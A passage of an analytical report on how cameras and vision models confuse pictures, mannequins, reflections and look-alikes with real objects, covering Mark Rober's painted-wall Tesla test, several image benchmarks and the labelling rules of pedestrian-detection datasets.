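*Mark Rober's Tesla video was more than a little weird* (Hawkins, 2025) reviews the accusations that followed the video. Some concern Rober's motive, since Luminar lent the car and promoted the video on its website before removing it, though Rober says he received no compensation. The hole the Tesla left had a suspiciously cartoon-like outline, so someone had probably cut the foam beforehand. That suggests Rober expected the car to go through the wall, but cutting the foam wouldn't have made the wall harder for the car to detect.

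The accusation that Autopilot was off was potentially more serious. Rober released raw footage in which the system is on until 17 frames before impact, and he says his feet weren't touching the pedals. Hawkins points out that American regulators had found Autopilot disengaging shortly before impact in 16 earlier crashes.

The late disengagement can't explain why the car failed to stop. At 42 miles per hour, or 18.8 metres per second, a car that brakes hard at 8 metres per second squared needs

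$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{18.8^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 22 \text{ metres}$$

Seventeen frames last 0.7 seconds at 24 frames per second, and less at higher frame rates. The Tesla was therefore at most about 13 metres from the wall when Autopilot switched off. It should have begun to brake well before then.

Critics also noticed that Rober filmed more than one take. Tesla North's *Busted* (2025) quotes a viewer who saw that Autopilot came on at 39 miles per hour in the published video but at 42, and much closer to the wall, in the raw footage. Hawkins finds it unsurprising that a YouTuber films several takes. But if Rober chose the most striking of an unknown number of runs, the video shows that the car can fail, but not how often it does.

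A more serious weakness, which got less attention, is that the crash doesn't establish that the picture made any difference. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), an entry in the same incident monitor that lists the stop-sign T-shirt, takes the crash as a sign of the limits of camera-only systems. But Hawkins recalls that Teslas on Autopilot had driven into emergency vehicles parked at the roadside, and that Tesla knew the system had difficulty with truck trailers crossing its path, though neither looks like empty road. Autopilot might have driven into a plain grey wall as well. One run at an unpainted wall would have shown whether the crash was due to depiction confusion or a general failure to detect obstacles.

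### Repeats with newer hardware

Many critics objected that Rober had tested Autopilot, Tesla's older system, rather than Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is more capable but still needs a driver's supervision. The self-driving car blog 4brad argued that nobody should expect a system like Autopilot to handle such a wall. A reader replied that the many older Teslas on the road can still crash. Hawkins said that FSD relies on the same cameras and might have made the same error.

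Kyle Paul, another YouTuber, tried it within days. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that he drove a Model Y with the older HW 3 and FSD version 12.5.4.2 towards a printed wall several times and had to brake manually on each run. A Cybertruck with the newer HW 4 and FSD 13 stopped by itself in every run, and its screen showed the obstacle early on.

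The Model Y runs show that switching from Autopilot to FSD was not enough. Because a truck held up the wall, Paul couldn't let the car drive into it, so the runs only show that the car hadn't braked by the time he did. It probably wouldn't have braked in time. When he crept forward afterwards, the display first picked up the car's own shadow on the wall, according to his quotes in Futurism, and picked up the wall itself only when the car was almost touching it. Rober suggested, according to Carscoops, that even this late detection may have come from the ultrasonic parking sensors rather than the cameras.

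It is unclear whether newer hardware explains the Cybertruck's success, because the vehicle, cameras, computer, software and light all differed from those in the Model Y test. MotorBiscuit notes that the Cybertruck runs took place in the evening. A printed daytime road doesn't darken with the sky around it, and headlights brighten a nearby wall more than a distant road. The picture may therefore have been easier for any system to recognise as a picture. Running the Model Y again in the evening would have helped to test this.

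Supercar Blondie describes Paul testing a 2024 Model Y with HW 4 and FSD 13, which also repeatedly detected the wall and stopped. If this was a separate trial, it may be better evidence, because the Cybertruck's shape and camera positions don't account for the result. But it could be a garbled account of the first trial, since in the other reports a Model Y failed and only a Cybertruck stopped.

Paul's runs are decent evidence that the two set-ups differ, because one failed every time and the other never did. But there were too few runs to show that the newer one is reliable. By the same formula as for the stop signs, five successes in five runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. All of this software dates from March 2025 or earlier, and Tesla has since replaced it, so these results may not apply to a car bought in late 2026.

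### The same sensor and two opposite errors

Hawkins reports that Tesla dropped the forward radar from its cars in 2021 and switched to cameras. The painted wall seems to support restoring a distance sensor, but the projected pedestrian fooled a car that had one. Whether an extra sensor helps depends on how the car combines its data with the camera's. The table assumes a camera system that both pictures fool and an ideal distance sensor, which always detects a wall and never detects a projection.

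| The car brakes when an obstacle registers on | Projected pedestrian | Painted wall |
|---|---|---|
| The camera | Brakes for nothing | Hits the wall |
| Either sensor | Brakes for nothing | Stops |
| Both sensors | Drives on, correctly | Hits the wall |
| The distance sensor | Drives on, correctly | Stops |

A "better safe than sorry" policy corresponds to the second row. It would have stopped the car before it hit the foam wall, but it doesn't prevent braking for phantoms. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents phantom braking but lets the car drive into the wall. The Lexus's behavior fits either the second or the fourth row, and a test with a projected pedestrian would have shown which.

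The fourth row gets both cases right only because neither trial contains anything the distance sensor misses or can't identify. A real radar can miss a parked van, and no distance sensor can read a speed limit. Measuring distance also doesn't help distinguish a solid likeness from the real thing. The child in Rober's tests was a mannequin, as Tangermann mentions. The Tesla failed to avoid it in fog and in heavy rain, according to The Car Guide, and the Lexus got credit for avoiding it.

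## Image tests of models and people on real objects and look-alikes

A car can treat a mannequin differently from a child only if it can tell them apart in its camera images. Image tests measure how well models can do that. They leave out braking and steering, but they let researchers test a model on a thousand pictures with several wordings of the prompt and count the errors, which is hardly possible on a road.

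### Real and look-alike images under two prompts

Cohen and colleagues published the most direct test in November 2025. They collected about 1,200 images from public repositories and search engines and named the set RoLA, short for "Real or LookAlike". About 500 images show real instances, and about 700 show toys, sculptures, drawings and chance resemblances. Twelve of the sixteen categories are animals, from cats to scorpions, and the others are bikes, cars, houses and airplanes. The researchers varied material, colour, viewpoint and lighting so that simple cues would not reveal which images were real. For example, the alligators include statues in several colours.

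The model was ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP. It compared each image with two prompts, such as "A photo of a real horse" and "An image of an object that looks like a horse". Its answer was the prompt with the higher cosine similarity to the image. If a bronze horse scored 0.27 with the first prompt and 0.29 with the second (invented numbers), the answer would be "look-alike". Both prompts contain the word "horse", so the test doesn't measure whether CLIP recognises a horse.

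This pair of prompts did best and got 81% of the images right. Always answering "look-alike" would get about 58%, because 700 of the 1,200 images are look-alikes. When the researchers kept the "real" prompt and changed the other to "An artificial horse", accuracy fell to 74%. Changing it to "A photo of a horse pareidolia" (pareidolia is seeing faces or figures in random patterns) lowered accuracy to 59%, hardly better than always answering "look-alike".

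### A direction from real to look-alike

Cohen and colleagues then built a classifier from example images instead of words. For each category $k$, they subtracted the average embedding of the real images from the average embedding of the look-alikes:

$$d_k = \bar{e}_{\text{look-alike},k} - \bar{e}_{\text{real},k}$$

If each embedding had only two numbers, real horses might average (0.9, 0.1) and look-alike horses (0.8, 0.4). Subtracting the real average from the look-alike average gives (−0.1, 0.3). Both averages include whatever makes an image horse-like, so subtracting mostly cancels it and leaves what changes between a horse and a likeness of one.

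To classify the horses, the researchers left out the horse images and averaged the differences from the other fifteen categories. With $K = 16$ categories, the direction for category $k$ is

$$\hat{d}^{(-k)} = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i \neq k} d_i$$

They computed the cosine similarity between each image embedding and this direction, and counted the image as a look-alike if the similarity was at least 0.22. This classified 87.8% of the images correctly without any prompt, so a difference learned from spiders, cars and houses also worked for horses.

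The direction can also correct a prompt. Cohen and colleagues moved the prompt's embedding $t$ along it by a step size $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{t} = (1-\alpha)\,t \pm \alpha\,\hat{d}^{(-k)}$$

The minus sign makes a prompt more "real" and the plus sign makes it more "look-alike". When they shifted both prompts with an $\alpha$ of 0.12, the wording "horse pareidolia" went from 61% to 94%. Using one shifted prompt and a cut-off, they reached about 95%. (As printed, the formula for this last method has the signs the other way round, which would reverse the answers, so it is probably a misprint.)

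| Method | What decides the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | Always "look-alike" | About 58% |
| One look-alike prompt | Similarity to the prompt, with a cut-off | 58% at best |
| One "real" prompt | Similarity to the prompt, with a cut-off | 69% at best |
| Two prompts | The more similar prompt | 81% at best |
| Direction alone | Similarity to the direction, with a cut-off | 88% |
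| Two shifted prompts | The more similar prompt | 94% at best |
| One shifted prompt | Similarity to the prompt, with a cut-off | About 95% |

These results suggest that the embedding already contains the distinction and that ordinary wording reaches it poorly. Comparing two prompts is also a measurement along a direction. If $t_r$ and $t_l$ are the embeddings of the "real" and "look-alike" prompts, scaled to length 1, then

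$$\cos(e,t_l) > \cos(e,t_r) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad e \cdot (t_l - t_r) > 0$$

Both methods therefore multiply the same 512 numbers from the image embedding by a list of weights and compare the sum with a cut-off. One method gets its weights from words and the other from example images. Since both use the same embedding, the better result from example images can't come from additional information about the image being classified. The words apparently gave a direction that only partly lined up with the difference between real things and look-alikes.

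### How far to trust the 95%

Cohen and colleagues tried several cut-offs and step sizes and reported the best results. They also measured accuracy "over all images" rather than on a separate test set. Both choices make a method look better than it is, but the effect is probably small here. With 1,200 images, the standard error of an accuracy of 88% is about one percentage point, since $\sqrt{0.88 \times 0.12 / 1200} \approx 0.009$. Picking the best of several settings might add two or three points by chance, much less than the 14-point gap between 81% and 95%.

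Another problem is that the direction had a cut-off that suited it, whereas the comparison of two prompts picks whichever is more similar to the image, however small the difference. If the "real" prompt fits nearly every image slightly better, CLIP will label too many images "real", even if it ranks them perfectly from most to least real. Adjusting the cut-off would fix this without any new information. Cohen and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a prompt pair with an adjusted cut-off, so it's unclear how much of the gap between 81% and 88% is due to the words themselves.

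The direction may also measure something that often accompanies being real, such as a natural background. Photographs of living animals mostly have grass, branches or sky in the background, while toys and figurines often stand on a table or in front of a plain backdrop. For one look-alike chameleon, the captioning model generated "3d rendering of a chameleon on a white background". Leaving out a category doesn't rule out this explanation, because the backgrounds probably differ in the same way in the other fifteen. Photographs of living chameleons on white paper would be a good test.

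Their image searches provide a partly independent check, because they used a different collection of web images and a step size fixed beforehand on separate images. Shifting the query raised the share of real instances in the top five results from 23% to 78% when the query was only the object's name, and from 66% to 83% when it was "a photo of a real [object]". The shifted query "a photo of a [object]" reached 86%, so including "real" no longer helped. Searches for look-alikes improved less, from 46% to 60% with the wording that did best in the classification test.

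The searches make it unlikely that tuning explains the whole effect. They don't rule out backgrounds as an explanation, because a shift towards outdoor photographs would also return more photographs of living animals. This matters for driving because a statue or mannequin often stands where a person might, so a classifier that relied on the background would mistake it for a person. RoLA can't be used to measure how large this problem is, because "person" isn't one of its categories.

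CLIP ViT-B/32 was also four years old when the study appeared, so its results are weak evidence of what newer models can do. The researchers didn't report how many of the 1,200 images people classify correctly, but they did have crowd workers judge search results. The disagreements were mostly about similar animals, such as a pig and a warthog, which suggests that people can tell real objects from look-alikes fairly easily.

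### Newer models on printed faces

Scores for current vision-language models on toys, posters and mannequins are hard to find. The closest test comes from face recognition, where an impostor may attack a system by holding a printed photograph or a screen up to the camera. In *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models*, Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested 16 openly available models on more than 31,000 images of live faces and of faces on paper or screens. Each model had to score each image from 0 (certainly an attack) to 1 (certainly a real person).

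The study averages two error rates, the share of attacks that a model accepts and the share of live faces that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. The best model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, averaged 31.1% over four datasets. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B, from the same family but with a different language component, scored 50% on all four. The language component may therefore matter as much as the image component, which fits the finding that CLIP's embeddings contain more information than prompts extract.

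No model did well on every dataset. InternVL3-8B had an error of 9.2% on CASIA-FASD, which includes warped and cut photographs, but 47.3% on Replay-Attack. Bent paper is presumably easier to notice than a flat, high-resolution print or screen. A face that fills the picture also leaves out the frame and the hand holding the photograph, so these images may be harder to classify than an image of a poster across a street.

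Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues then looked for information that the models' written answers leave out. They recorded the raw scores each model gave to 40 variants of "yes" and "no" as its next word, and trained a small network to classify the images from those scores. When the training and test images came from the same dataset, the error fell by 11 to 21 percentage points for all four models, including InternVL3-8B (from 31.3% to 16.2%). When the training and test images came from different datasets, the error rose slightly for three of the four, including InternVL3-8B (from 33.4% to 36.0%).

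This is a reason to be cautious about RoLA. A classifier trained on a model's internal representations can outperform the model's own answers because it has learned to tell real objects from look-alikes, or because it has learned features specific to one collection, such as its cameras and lighting. The image searches are evidence that the RoLA direction carries over to other images, but Cohen and colleagues didn't measure its classification accuracy on a second labelled collection.

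The 16 models are small by current standards, with between 2 and 13 billion parameters, and several date from 2023 or 2024. The largest commercial models may do better on the same images.

### Objects that are only in the mirror

A robot that reaches for a chair it sees in a mirror makes a similar mistake to one that reaches for a chair in a photograph, because the chair isn't where it seems to be. But a reflection isn't a depiction, since nobody made it to show anything, and the reflected chair does exist.

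Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Depth Lies*, tested ten vision-language models on 1,011 images with mirrors, glass, water and other reflective surfaces. In one task, a model had to determine whether an object was visible directly, only in a reflection, or both. It got credit only if it answered three related questions about the object correctly. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest, at 37.4%, and GPT-5.4 scored 30.5%. People scored 85.1% on the same kind of image, and random answers would score 12.3%.

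The models score lower under the strict scoring than they would on single questions. If Gemini's three answers were independent and equally accurate, its 37.4% would mean it got about 72% of single questions right, since $0.72^3 \approx 0.37$. On the same assumption, people would get about 95% right and guessing would get 50%. The models are clearly better than chance, but someone who asked only one question would often get an answer that the model would contradict on the next question.

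The researchers had marked the reflective areas in the images, so failing to notice the mirror can't explain the errors. The models also received depth maps, which record the distance to every point. A depth map would show a poster as a flat surface, but it shows the wrong distance for a mirror because the sensor measures the whole path of the light to the mirror and on to the object. The reflected chair therefore appears to be behind the wall.

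People still benefited from the depth maps, improving from 85.1% to 92.3%. Qwen3.5-9B, the only model that Yin and colleagues tested with and without the maps, did not benefit. On questions about whether moving in a certain direction risked a collision, adding depth to the plain image lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 36.0%. The depth measurements help someone who knows that a mirror distorts them, but the model seems to have treated them as accurate.

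Virtual objects in augmented reality, where a headset or phone adds computer graphics to a view of the room, cause some of the same errors. *Advancing the Understanding and Evaluation of AR-Generated Scenes* (2025) describes a GPT model that failed to recognize that a toy elephant and a pot were virtual when they had realistic shadows. Models did well on ordinary photographs and correctly treated real objects in odd places as real, but they mistook some badly rendered virtual objects for physical fakes, such as artificial plants. These are selected examples, so they show which cues can mislead a model but not how often this happens.

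### Illusory faces and the wording of the question

Wood grain or an electrical socket can look like a face by chance. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) tested six small or older models on photographs of such illusory faces. The models classified each face-like region as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. Human annotators had chosen something other than "human" for 3,408 of the regions, but three models, among them LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, answered "human" for 45% to 56% of these.

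The answer "human" here means that the pattern looks like a human face, not necessarily that a person is present. The model may also have given that answer without responding to the face, so Chen and colleagues compared 400 of the regions with other parts of the same photographs, with versions of the regions cut into small tiles and shuffled, and with patches of each region's average colour. The table gives the share of "human" answers when the researchers described each category as a kind of face.

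| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled region | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, one text per category | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, four texts per category | 36% | 30% | 22% | 0% |

LLaVA-1.5 was responding to the arrangement of the face, since it answered "human" less often as the arrangement disappeared. Qwen2-VL answered "human" just as often without a face. When asked to describe a patch of plain colour, it described a person in all 20 cases, and it produced the same descriptions with no image. A driving or security system with this fault would report people who aren't there, but that wouldn't be depiction confusion, because the error occurs without a depiction.

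Chen and colleagues tested the same version of CLIP that Cohen and colleagues used, and its answers depended heavily on the alternatives it was given. With one text per category, the text for "other" was "none of the above", which describes nothing an image could resemble, so CLIP labeled most of the shuffled regions "human". With four texts per category, including concrete descriptions for "other" such as a texture or pattern, most of those answers disappeared. The imaginary classifier had a similar problem with the bronze horse because it had no label for "statue".

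SmolVLM came closest to the human judgment. It labelled almost every real face as human, but did the same for only about one in twenty illusory faces. It has roughly as many parameters as Qwen2-VL, so size doesn't explain the difference between the two. RetinaFace, a specialised face detector, accepted only about 1% of the illusory faces, so a narrower model can be less prone to this mistake than one that has to choose among five words.

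A model that answers in sentences can say both what an object is and what it looks like. In an example from *MANBench* (2025), a set of test questions for models and people, GPT-4o wrote that a bag "unintentionally resembles a face" and correctly chose anger as its apparent emotion. This is equivalence, the desired response to a likeness, but one example doesn't show how reliably GPT-4o responds this way.

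### Plastic tools that models failed to name

Robots may also encounter solid copies of familiar objects. Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025), in *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, photographed ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects from above and had eight vision-language models describe them. Despite the title, the models didn't have to tell the printed objects from real ones, so the study mostly concerns cross-depiction failure, the opposite of mistaking a depiction for the real thing.

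All eight models had lower scores on the printed objects under CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption matches human descriptions. Qwen 2.5 VL's score fell from 1.43 to 0.60. Some of the mistakes would matter in robotics. One model described a plastic wing nut as chocolate, and another described a plastic bolt as a firearm.

The two sets mostly contain different objects, which weakens the comparison. Only the hammer, the screwdriver and the adjustable wrench have versions in both sets. Four of the printed objects are nuts and two are bolts, which may be harder to name from above than pliers, whatever the material. With only ten objects per set, the scores also vary a great deal. The difference of 0.83 for Qwen 2.5 VL is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be chance, but BLIP-2's fall from 0.94 to 0.13 is about three times its standard error.

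Tavella and colleagues also scored each caption by its CLIP similarity to the image, again with ViT-B/32. The average scores for real and printed objects were almost the same, even though the captions for the printed ones were often wrong. A benchmark that relied on this measure would have missed these errors.

### What a pedestrian detector mistook for people

Most of these tests use pictures that researchers chose because they are confusing, so the tests can't show how common such pictures are among a detector's errors on the road. Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, instead examined the errors of Checkerboards, a leading pedestrian detector of the time. They ran it on 4,024 video frames from the streets of Los Angeles, set its cut-off so that it made one false detection per ten frames, and sorted the resulting 402 false positives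 by hand.

The researchers sorted the errors into eleven kinds in three broad groups: boxes in the wrong place on a real person, boxes on the background, and mistakes in the benchmark's labels. Background errors were the most common, and the researchers name upright structures, tree leaves and traffic lights as the main sources. They don't mention posters or statues in this discussion, so depictions probably made up at most a small part of the total.

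However, some may be in the third group. The label errors were mostly areas that annotators should have marked for the test to ignore, and Zhang and colleagues marked posters and statues this way in their corrected labels. A box around a statue could therefore have counted as the annotators' mistake instead of the detector's.

The result is also specific to its time, because Checkerboards used hand-designed measures of edges and colour instead of a neural network. Mistaking a tree or a traffic light for a person is a cruder error than mistaking a statue for one. As detectors stop making the cruder errors, depictions could make up a larger share of the errors that remain, even if detectors mistake just as many of them for people. Sorting the errors of a current detector would show whether that has happened.

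On the same task, people who saw single frames in random order, without the rest of the video, made about a tenth as many errors as the best detectors when both found about 95% of the pedestrians.

### Look-alikes and people

People respond to resemblance too, but they usually correct themselves quickly. Cohen and colleagues cite brain recordings by Wardle and colleagues, in which the brain first responded to anything that resembled a face and within about 250 milliseconds separated illusory faces from real ones. They also cite experiments in which people searching among other objects found real faces fastest, illusory faces more slowly, and objects without a face most slowly.

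This order fits a fast response to the resemblance followed by a slower judgment of whether the face is real. Chen and colleagues point out that a person can see a face in a socket and still know that nobody is there, while a model has to express both in a single category word. The RoLA direction loosely resembles the slower judgment, because it measures whether something is real or a look-alike separately from its category. But the recordings concern faces, which the brain may handle differently from cars or horses, and the direction needs no extra time to correct an earlier answer.

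Children need experience to learn this correction, and it can also fail in adults. In 2026, police in Macon, Missouri, received several calls about a man who had been standing in the back of a truck trailer for a long time. Jalopnik's *Drivers Call Cops After Being Fooled By A Sticker* reports that he was part of a picture on the trailer's rear door. The picture also showed boxes inside the open truck and the bottom edge of the raised door.

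The drivers had more information than a model given a single photograph, since they could watch the man for a while and see that he never moved. But a driver following a truck at a constant distance sees it from nearly the same angle, so the pictured view into the trailer hardly changes, and a real one wouldn't either. Having two eyes also doesn't help much with depth at highway distances. The picture also put the man in a plausible place, unlike a billboard that shows a van above the road.

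It is unclear how many drivers passed the truck without calling, so the story doesn't provide an error rate for people, just as the braking incidents don't provide one for cars. The callers may not have been sure the man was real. A needless call does little harm, so calling can be reasonable even if the probability that he is real is fairly low. Similarly, a car with a "better safe than sorry" policy may brake for something that might not be a pedestrian.

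Jalopnik also mentions a driver in Glasgow who hit a wall that week, apparently after mistaking a mural on it for a tunnel. That would be the same error the Tesla made when it drove through Rober's painted wall.

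## How training sets and safety tests label depictions

A pedestrian detector learns what counts as a person from images in which annotators have drawn boxes around people. These images also contain posters, shop-window mannequins and statues, so the annotators need a rule for those too. They can box a poster as a person, give it a separate label, mark the area to be ignored, or draw nothing. Marking an area to be ignored affects the detector differently from drawing nothing.

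### Rules for posters, statues and mannequins

In *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) added boxes around people to 5,000 street images from 27 cities, nearly all German. They also asked annotators to search every image for "fake humans", meaning statues, mannequins, reflections and people on posters, and to mark those areas as ignore regions. An ignore region counts neither as a person nor as background, so both training and scoring skip it. Zhang and colleagues had used much the same rule a year earlier, when they relabelled the Los Angeles frames they had used to test the Checkerboards detector.

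*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection with more than nine times as many images. Its annotators instead gave depictions of people, "e.g. large poster", and reflections in shop windows a separate object class. They reserved ignore regions for figures less than 20 pixels high, groups they couldn't separate into individuals, and anything they doubted was a person. The description doesn't mention statues or mannequins. An annotator could have boxed a statue as a depiction, since the poster is only an example, or drawn no box.

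Waymo, whose robotaxis stopped for the stop-sign T-shirt, also publishes driving data for researchers, with its labeling rules in a separate document. *InsightSeg* (2026), a study of models that outline objects according to written instructions, quotes the rule on likenesses of people: "Mannequins, statues, billboards, posters, or reflections of people are not labeled." *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025) lists the same exclusions and adds dummies, covered objects and people indoors, but its wording may not be Waymo's own because a language model converted the rules into a structured list.

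The table also includes two general collections discussed earlier, the ImageNet challenge and Open Images. The ImageNet entry is based only on the images that GoogLeNet got wrong.

| Data set | What annotators do with a likeness | Effect on training | If a model reports the object at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet challenge | Label it as the object | One more example of the object | Correct |
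| Open Images | Label it as the object and set "IsDepiction" to 1 | Depends on whether training uses the field | Depends on whether the test uses the field |
| EuroCity Persons | Give posters and reflections their own class | An example of background, or of a separate class | Error |
| CityPersons | Mark an ignore region | None | Not counted |
| Los Angeles frames, relabelled | Mark an ignore region | None | Not counted |
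| Waymo | Draw nothing | An example of background | Error, under the usual scoring |

None of the four driving datasets labels a poster as a person. If detectors trained on them still mark posters as people, it isn't because annotators were told to label them that way. Carmakers also train on private data, whose labelling rules aren't public, so we don't know how pictures were labelled in the data behind the Li Auto that braked for a picture of a van.

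Labels can also be merged or dropped after annotation, before they reach the detector. *nuScenes* (2020), another driving dataset, comes with its annotator instructions and full list of categories, but its detection task uses a shorter list. A table in the supplement maps the full list to the shorter one. Bendy and rigid buses both become "bus", while ambulances and police vehicles become "void". If a table like this merged "statue" with "pedestrian", the detector wouldn't learn to tell them apart from these labels, even if the annotators had carefully separated them.

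### The effect of each rule on a detector

During training, a detector proposes many candidate boxes in an image and gives each one a probability $p$ of containing a person. The annotators' boxes supply the target $y$, which is 1 for a person and 0 for background. With a standard loss function, training pushes the raw score behind $p$ up or down in proportion to

$$w\,(y - p)$$

where the weight $w$ is 0 in an ignore region and 1 elsewhere. Suppose a detector gives a poster of a woman in a coat a probability of 0.9. If annotators boxed her as a person, the push is +0.1, and the detector becomes slightly more confident in its mistake. If they drew nothing, the push is −0.9, which is a strong correction. In an ignore region it is 0.

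The poster's score still changes during training, because the detector keeps learning from real people in other images. What it learns about coats, faces and upright outlines raises the score of anything else that has them, including the poster. The poster is in an ignore region, so no training signal lowers its score. Training with ignore regions therefore never teaches the detector that a poster isn't a person, and its score for a poster depends on how much the poster resembles the people it has learned from.

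Leaving the poster unmarked therefore corrects the detector more than marking it does, but only if training uses the part of the image with the poster, which it often doesn't. Faster R-CNN, the detector that did best on both CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, trains on a small sample of its candidate boxes. Suppose it has 10,000 candidates in an image, 20 of them on the poster, and picks 100 at random. On average, it would pick one box on the poster for every five times it trains on the image, and the other boxes would mostly show road, sky and walls. These figures are invented, but Braun and colleagues describe the real sample as usually several orders of magnitude smaller than the full set of candidates.

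When a dataset labels depictions separately, a detector's designers can treat them as background, ignore them, or train the detector to report "depiction" as a separate answer. Braun and colleagues apparently treated them as background in their experiments, since they write that training on depictions as additional classes is still to be tried.

Pedestrian detectors can mistake cyclists and other riders for pedestrians, as they can posters of people. In a test that counted this confusion with riders as an error, a detector trained only on pedestrians missed 11.0% of pedestrians on average. Adding "rider" as a second class reduced this to 10.3%. Adding a class for posters might also help, but a rider comes with a bicycle or motorbike that is easy to see, while a life-size poster may differ from a person only at its edges. The detector also had roughly 11,000 riders to learn from.

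### Scores that include or leave out posters

The percentages in the last paragraph are miss rates. A detector can miss fewer people by reporting more boxes, so researchers measure its misses together with its false positives:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{people missed}}{\text{all people}} \qquad \text{FPPI} = \frac{\text{false boxes}}{\text{images}}$$

FPPI stands for false positives per image. Researchers adjust the detector's cut-off until it makes, say, one false box per ten images, and then measure the miss rate. Braun and colleagues averaged the miss rate over nine such points, from one false box per hundred images to one per image.

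The label rule affects this score even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a detector draws 100 false boxes in 1,000 images, 40 of them on posters. Under the EuroCity rule, its FPPI is 0.10. Under the CityPersons rule, the boxes on posters don't count, so its FPPI is 0.06. Its cut-off can then be lowered until its FPPI reaches 0.10, so it finds more people and its miss rate falls.

A more important consequence is that the CityPersons score can't measure depiction confusion. If two detectors do equally well on real people, they get the same score even if one boxes every poster and the other boxes none. The two would behave very differently in a car.

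Braun and colleagues counted boxes on depictions as errors because of what such errors mean in a car, though they note that their labels also allow more lenient scoring. This let them check how much posters contribute to the false positives of Faster R-CNN. They don't quote a percentage in the text, but they report that the share from depictions and reflections grew as they raised the cut-off, because other errors disappeared faster. They describe errors on posters and reflections as among the hardest to remove.

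This partly answers whether depictions make up more of the errors in better detectors, a question the study of Checkerboards left open. Two years later, the detector used a neural network instead of hand-designed measures, and depictions and reflections were prominent among its errors. But the streets, cameras and label rules had changed too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the better detector. Faster R-CNN is also an old detector by now, so its errors may not resemble those of a current one.

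The result also limits what a higher cut-off can achieve. Some posters seem to have scored above nearly everything else that wasn't a person, and a stricter cut-off removes posters before people only if the posters score lower.

Braun and colleagues mention that some of these confident errors involved depictions and reflections more than 80 pixels high. By their camera's calibration, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 100 pixels high at 25 metres. Height in the image is inversely proportional to distance, so the same person appears 80 pixels high at about 31 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in a little over two seconds. A false detection of a life-size poster at this range could therefore affect braking if the software also placed the figure in the car's path.

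### The case for ignore regions

Benchmark designers introduced ignore regions for unclear or crowded pedestrians, not for posters. In a street image, a dark smudge under an awning may or may not be a pedestrian, and a crowd at a crossing may be too dense to separate into individuals. If annotators leave these areas unmarked, training treats the smudge and part of the crowd as background, and the detector learns to miss people who look similar.

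Two experiments measured the benefit of skipping ignore regions during training. Zhang and colleagues changed Faster R-CNN in five steps, and the step that stopped training from sampling ignore regions as background lowered the miss rate on the Los Angeles frames from 12.7% to 11.4%. On their own images, Braun and colleagues got a miss rate of 9.4% when training skipped the ignore regions and 10.9% when it did not, a larger gain than they got from increasing the training data by a third.

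Neither result justifies putting posters in ignore regions. The EuroCity ignore regions don't contain posters, because posters have their own class. The Los Angeles ones do, but Zhang and colleagues describe the regions in that experiment as places where an annotator can't tell whether a person is present, or can't tell individuals in a group apart. A bus advert usually fits neither description, because the annotator knows it isn't a person, and putting it in an ignore region discards that information.

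A better argument for ignoring posters is that training a detector to treat them as background might make it miss more people. If a photograph of a poster showing a woman has almost the same pixels as a photograph of a woman, training that lowers the detector's "person" score for the first also lowers it for the second. In a car, missing a person is a worse error than mistaking a poster for one. The size of the effect depends on whether the image contains anything else that distinguishes the two, such as a frame or a fold in the paper. An ignore region avoids the problem because the poster is labelled neither as a person nor as background.

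Neither study compared ignoring posters with treating them as background. The closest evidence comes from the opposite choice, labeling look-alikes as people. Braun and colleagues ran a half-trained detector on their training images and added the 11,000 false boxes it was most confident about to the labels as pedestrians, equal to 10% of the real pedestrians. The miss rate of Faster R-CNN rose from 9.4% to 12.7%.

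Adding about twice as many false boxes in random places made no difference, and adding five times as many raised the miss rate by only 0.5 points. Wrong labels therefore do much more damage when the box contains something that resembles a person. A rule requiring annotators to box posters as people would produce this kind of label, but the experiment probably overstates the rule's effect. Few streets have one poster for every ten pedestrians, and many of the 11,000 boxes may have been on trees and poles, which look less like people than posters do.

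Leaving posters without a box also carries a risk when annotators make mistakes. Braun and colleagues deleted a quarter of the pedestrian boxes at random, so that training could treat those people as background. The miss rate of another detector, R-FCN, rose by 1.7 points, or by 3.0 points with hard example mining, which concentrates training on the boxes the detector gets most wrong. This technique is also a natural way to make a detector learn from posters, since it selects errors such as a poster with a probability of 0.9. But it treats a pedestrian whom the annotators overlooked the same way as a poster they deliberately left out.

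According to *InsightSeg*, Waymo's annotators don't label an object if the camera image doesn't show whether it is a pedestrian. Mannequins and posters therefore become background, but so do some real people who are in the shade or far away. The EuroCity rule gives clear depictions their own class and marks unclear cases as ignore regions. It seems to be the best of these rules for separating depictions from people, although the class doesn't help if the training software discards it.

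### Written rules and actual labels

An audit of label rules can show what a data set's makers asked for, but not what the annotators did. The rules are enough to explain some things, such as why the CityPersons score leaves out posters, but there are several reasons to expect the annotators' labels to differ from them.

Annotation software can affect which depictions get labeled. For CityPersons, a tool used existing outlines to show annotators each person in turn, and asked them to choose a category and draw a line from head to feet. This made people hard to overlook. The outlines didn't cover posters and statues, so annotators had to search the whole image for those, and they probably missed more posters than people. A missed poster gets no ignore region, so training can use it as background and the test counts a box on it as an error, as under Waymo's rule.

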